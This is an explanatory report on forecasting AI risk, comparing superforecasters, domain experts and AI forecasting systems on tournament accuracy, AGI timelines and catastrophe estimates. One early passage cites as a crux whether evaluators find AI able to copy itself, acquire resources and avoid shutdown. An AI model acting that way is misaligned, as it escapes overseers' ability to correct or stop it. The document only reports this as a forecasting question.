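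Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but that such a finding would raise their risk estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if evaluators didn't find this.

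On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped for more, but they point out that people who expected a single answer to bring them together would probably already disagree less. The two groups were also mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

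The groups' longer-term forecasts were close. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

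These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did when humans spread. Many skeptics still found their own estimates worryingly high.

### The first 38 answers

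By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be luck. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

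Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

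On AI, the superforecasters did clearly worse. The institute looked at the probabilities that each group had given to four outcomes that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
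| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. A single surprise like this can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Four surprises are stronger evidence. The experts were surprised too, but their forecasts were better than the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would make all four together about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' would. If one burst of progress caused all four, the ratio would be only about two to four.

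Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters' caution brought them closer to the actual results. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Errors in opposite directions on different subjects help explain how the groups could be about equally accurate overall.

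The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores therefore give no reason to prefer the high or the low estimates of AI risk. However, these results are only weak evidence that forecasting skill and risk estimates are unrelated.

One reason is that a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise weakens correlations. Suppose a quarter of the variation in these scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.15, because random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of skill's share of the variation, which here is one half. With 169 people, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the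 study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3.

Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the scores are also weak evidence of who understands it. The institute had selected nearly everyone for forecasting skill or expertise, so their ability varied less, which made it harder to tell whether ability was related to their views. Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

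### The superforecasters catch up

Since mid-2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. In the early rounds, the experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

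Both groups still underestimated how fast AI would improve on some benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. That score meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, so a few solutions could make a forecast look very wrong.

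In the nine months to spring 2026, superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings from people who answered at both the start and end of that period. On the scale they used, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

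The superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier median year for AGI, 2047 against the experts' 2050. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it did. AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts are therefore partly about when a panel will recognise AGI, which could be after it arrives.

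Both dates are also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each thought 80% likely. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in the later 2050s.

In the XPT, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI had been 14 years later than the experts'. The definitions and the experts have changed since then, so the figures don't measure exactly how far anyone moved. But superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts on a more concrete question in the newer survey. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

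The spring results cover capabilities and social impact but give no new estimates of catastrophe. The latest catastrophe estimates here are the XPT's 2% and 12% from 2022 and the follow-up's 0.12% and 20% from 2023. The follow-up used a much narrower definition. An earlier AGI date does not necessarily mean that superforecasters have become equally worried. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

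### Who has been closest since 2025?

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the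 former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd, a LEAP panelist who argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reports that his own forecasts were also too slow. The ranking of company leaders is less certain than that of the other groups because leaders rarely attach probabilities to their public statements. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was too early. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

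### Missing knowledge or sensible caution?

One explanation for the superforecasters' results is that they didn't know enough about AI. Anyone who follows the news has some idea of how elections and wars usually go, and history provides many cases to count. A casual reader looking into AI in 2022 would mostly have found decades of broken promises. One superforecaster in the XPT recalled that many others took recent progress for more of the same hype, and that it was hard to get them to look closely enough to see the difference. The experts knew the field better and gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

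Defenders of the superforecasters can reply that starting from base rates was the right policy, even though it failed on AI. It worked better than the experts' optimism on hydrogen and carbon capture, and the "no change" rule did at least as well as individual forecasters across the 38 questions. When the evidence on AI changed, the superforecasters raised their expectations more than the experts did. AI researchers also have no special authority on some parts of the extinction question, such as how governments respond to threats and how wars end, and superforecasters may know more about these.

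The defence is weaker for forecasts made since 2025. By then superforecasters had seen AI beat expectations for several years, yet they again underestimated revenue and progress on several benchmarks. Calibrated forecasters shouldn't have to keep revising their forecasts in a predictable direction. These misses may share a cause, which would make them weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors. Together with the XPT results, though, they suggest that superforecasters needed to know more about AI to predict its capabilities well.

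It is harder to say what this means for their extinction estimates. Faster progress should probably raise them, since the superforecasters gave a higher risk when they assumed AGI by 2070. But the experts' 3% also depends on judgements about alignment, regulation and human resilience that benchmark results don't test.

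## Does accuracy on short-run questions tell us whose AI risk estimate to believe?

Suppose one forecaster has a long, well-calibrated record on questions that resolved within a year, and another has no record. The first gives a 0.4% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the second gives 3%. These are roughly the medians of the superforecasters and the experts in the XPT. Many people would lean towards 0.4% because of the record, assuming that whatever made the forecaster accurate about the next year also works for the end of the century.

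### The case for trusting the record

People who have never scored their own forecasts tend to be overconfident, and nobody will correct an overconfident forecast about extinction. A calibrated forecaster has at least learned from many corrections on other subjects. Good forecasters also start from how often similar things have happened, so a vivid story is less likely to persuade them. A five-step argument for or against catastrophe can sound convincing when each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, but the whole argument then has only a 33% chance of being right.

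Part of the skill is arithmetic that works over any period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the rule for a risk that has the same chance f every year, independently of other years:

risk over T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century. People who average the yearly risks would say 1%, and people who add them up would say 100%. A forecaster who knows how to compound risks should give more sensible long-range numbers, though few people expect the yearly risk from AI to stay constant.

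A forecaster's record on short-run questions is also the best public test available. Without it, people have to choose between the risk estimates of 0.4% and 3% on some other basis, such as seniority, eloquence or knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI is the most serious alternative, but outsiders struggle to judge it, and AI researchers disagree enormously about the risk of extinction.

### Why scores can't separate 3% from 0.4%

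| Outcome by 2100 | Brier score for 3% | Brier score for 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.0009 | 0.00002 |
| Extinction | 0.941 | 0.992 |

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the Brier scores for forecasts of 3% and 0.4% would differ by less than 0.001. Even if the true chance were exactly 3%, a forecaster who said 0.4% would score only about 0.0007 worse, averaged over both outcomes.

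We would learn very little from humanity's survival about who was right. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible today should, if humanity is still alive in 2101, give the 3% estimate a 49.3% chance of having been the better one. To reject the 3% estimate at the usual 5% significance level, we would need to observe about 99 independent risks of the same kind, none of which came about, and we can observe only one.

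We can't use short-run forecasting records to choose between a 3% and a 0.4% estimate of AI risk. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, a 3% risk is about 1 in 2,600 a year and a 0.4% risk is about 1 in 19,500. No tournament has enough questions with probabilities this low to distinguish between the two. Only 44 of Open Philanthropy's 743 scored forecasts were in its lowest band, 0–10%.

A forecaster could build a better record by answering hundreds of questions about lesser events that have a 1% or 2% chance of happening. That would show whether they handle small probabilities carefully, but not whether they understand what a very capable AI would do.

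### What old long-range forecasts can teach

Another approach is to check whether good short-run forecasters also made accurate long-range forecasts decades ago. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and found seven obstacles to learning much from them. Many were too vague, like a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Some precise ones were hard to check. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, the available sources didn't give figures for exactly that year.

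Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check the answers. Most exercises didn't compare the forecasts with those of a simple method, so a high success rate might just mean the questions were easy. Few could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Even a good study might use questions too different from those a grantmaker cares about.

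Tetlock's tournaments avoid most of these problems, but Muehlhauser points out that most Good Judgment Project forecasts were made only one to six months ahead. A forecast for 2100 covers a period about 300 times as long as a three-month forecast does. Muehlhauser also checked Tetlock's earlier study of experts, which covered longer periods, and found that accuracy fell towards chance by less than he had assumed, although people often cite the study as showing that accuracy falls to chance after five years.

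Large collections of public forecasts don't settle the question either. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, compares about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, with horizons from a day to ten years. Forecasts on a given question generally got better as its resolution approached, but forecasts were slightly more accurate on questions with longer horizons, as with Open Philanthropy's self-chosen questions. The blogger's estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the method.

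### A 25-year test

Tetlock and colleagues have some of the best evidence on longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers picked subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success. They could score the last answers in 2022.

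| Average over all horizons | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' calibration error | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Generalists' calibration error | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Specialists' resolution | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Generalists' resolution | 0.023 | 0.038 |

Specialists were clearly better at forecasting proliferation, even against a rule based on hindsight knowledge of how often countries went nuclear. They had no advantage on borders. The proliferation specialists won because they had twice the resolution. Calibration contributed almost nothing, since both groups were well calibrated on both subjects. Someone choosing between the groups by calibration alone would have had almost no reason to prefer the specialists.

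Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation. Specialists had no edge on borders, even in the shorter-range forecasts. Their early advantage on proliferation lasted for decades, which gives some support to people who trust short-run records. But that advantage came from knowing the subject, and a pattern across two subjects could easily be a coincidence.

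The researchers acknowledge that the study had small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. Of the 13 participants in 1988, 4 counted as proliferation specialists, as did 11 of the 34 in 1997. Most participants made more than 60 proliferation judgements in about an hour. All the positive answers on proliferation concerned India, Pakistan and North Korea. To test how fragile the results were, the researchers changed some of the outcomes. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers assumed that Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had happened.

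The answer scale is the biggest problem with applying the results to extinction. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. They answered zero 65% of the time. The XPT's estimates of 0.4% and 3% would both have been rounded to zero.

Forecasters might even learn the wrong habits from short-run success. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting slower change than seems likely, which works well over a few months but may fail over decades. Suppose a border has a 3% chance of moving each year. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right 97% of the time over one year, but less than half the time over 25. Assuming slow change would have improved the short-run records of the sceptics in the XPT's follow-up.

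The XPT itself found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates, though with too few questions to rule one out.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates at all. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters can't work out the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. They also have no theory from which to calculate it, as astronomers do with asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging such rare or unprecedented events. They also think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's personal judgement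 doesn't meet that standard.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND. They note that no one has a track record of forecasting AGI. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. They warn that a forecaster might be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a benchmark by a certain date, but badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

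Sarma and colleagues also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. That is fair for extinction but slightly overstated for AI milestones, on which the XPT's experts did better. Sarma and colleagues put little trust in specific AGI dates and much more in the general shift towards earlier ones, which appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people behind those methods read each other's work.

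RAND's advice doesn't depend on knowing the odds. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for AGI in the same way. This is one good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Another is that doing nothing also depends on a judgement that the risk is small enough to ignore.

The choice between 0.4% and 3% often wouldn't matter, because either figure would justify a lot of effort to reduce the risk. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives on average at 0.4%, and 24 million at 3%. But if the true risk were one in a billion, the same measure would save less than one life on average, and no forecasting record can rule that out. With one wording of the question, the public's median estimate was below one in a million, so such tiny numbers are worth considering. Forecasters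 with good records almost all give estimates far above one in a billion, but this is a weak reason to take the risk seriously, since they have mostly read the same arguments.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now have forecasting records too, so we can ask whether those records would be a reason to trust their estimates for 2100. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

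AI systems have done well against people on shared questions. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring 2026 round was also close, but about a year before that round the gap had been 20 points.

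Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, doubts the ForecastBench claim. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he objects that the superforecasters' results are two years old and that today's AI systems answer completely different questions, and he wants a direct contest. Hatch has a commercial interest, but he is right about ForecastBench. The institute admits that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results mostly resolve the objection about different questions, though the professionals there aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters.

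In September 2026 the institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe, in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general AI capability, with one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the project's page, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the process runs every week. The published forecast is the plain median of the four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with answers that LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June:

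| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, caused by AI | Experts, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | Experts, any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' figures imply a yearly risk of AI catastrophe that varies over time, at about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards. At a constant 0.01% a year, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be only about 0.7%.

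AI systems and superforecasters now have similar short-run records, but AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3%, while the estimate from superforecasters in the XPT was 2%. Some of the difference may come from the four years between the forecasts, but if forecasters with similar records give such different answers, we can't use those records to decide which estimate to believe.

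AIRO's connection to the record of forecasting accuracy is also rather indirect. The institute chose its four models for general capability, while the most accurate system on ForecastBench was a specialised one from another company. The four models also disagree, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Agreement between models wouldn't be strong evidence either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Kauk concludes that the models' answers aren't independent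 judgements and probably echo their training data, including surveys of experts.

### Is AI progress a special case?

Even excellent forecasting systems may be bad at forecasting AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. Alexander says these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

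Alexander adds that some experts see no problem. One argument for their view is that AI forecasts tend to be wrong together. Suppose forecasters correctly see a 20% chance of a burst of progress that would push ten benchmarks above their median forecasts. If the burst comes, they will be too low on all ten. Treating the benchmarks as independent makes this look like a one-in-a-thousand miss, but it came from a single event with a one-in-five chance. People also remember surprises better than forecasts that came true.

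This defence works well for one bad year but less well for several in a row. If each burst had an independent 20% chance, three in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so a tendency to underestimate AI seems more likely.

If AI systems share this tendency, AIRO's figures may be too low even by the models' own reasoning. When each model assumed that capabilities would reach the top quarter of its forecast range by March 2027, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones.

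People with excellent records on AI are weaker at forecasting politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, such as chatbots developing into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Extending a trend line works well for computing power but badly for politics. An extinction estimate requires forecasting both what AI will be able to do and how governments and companies will respond, and a good record on one is little evidence of skill at the other.
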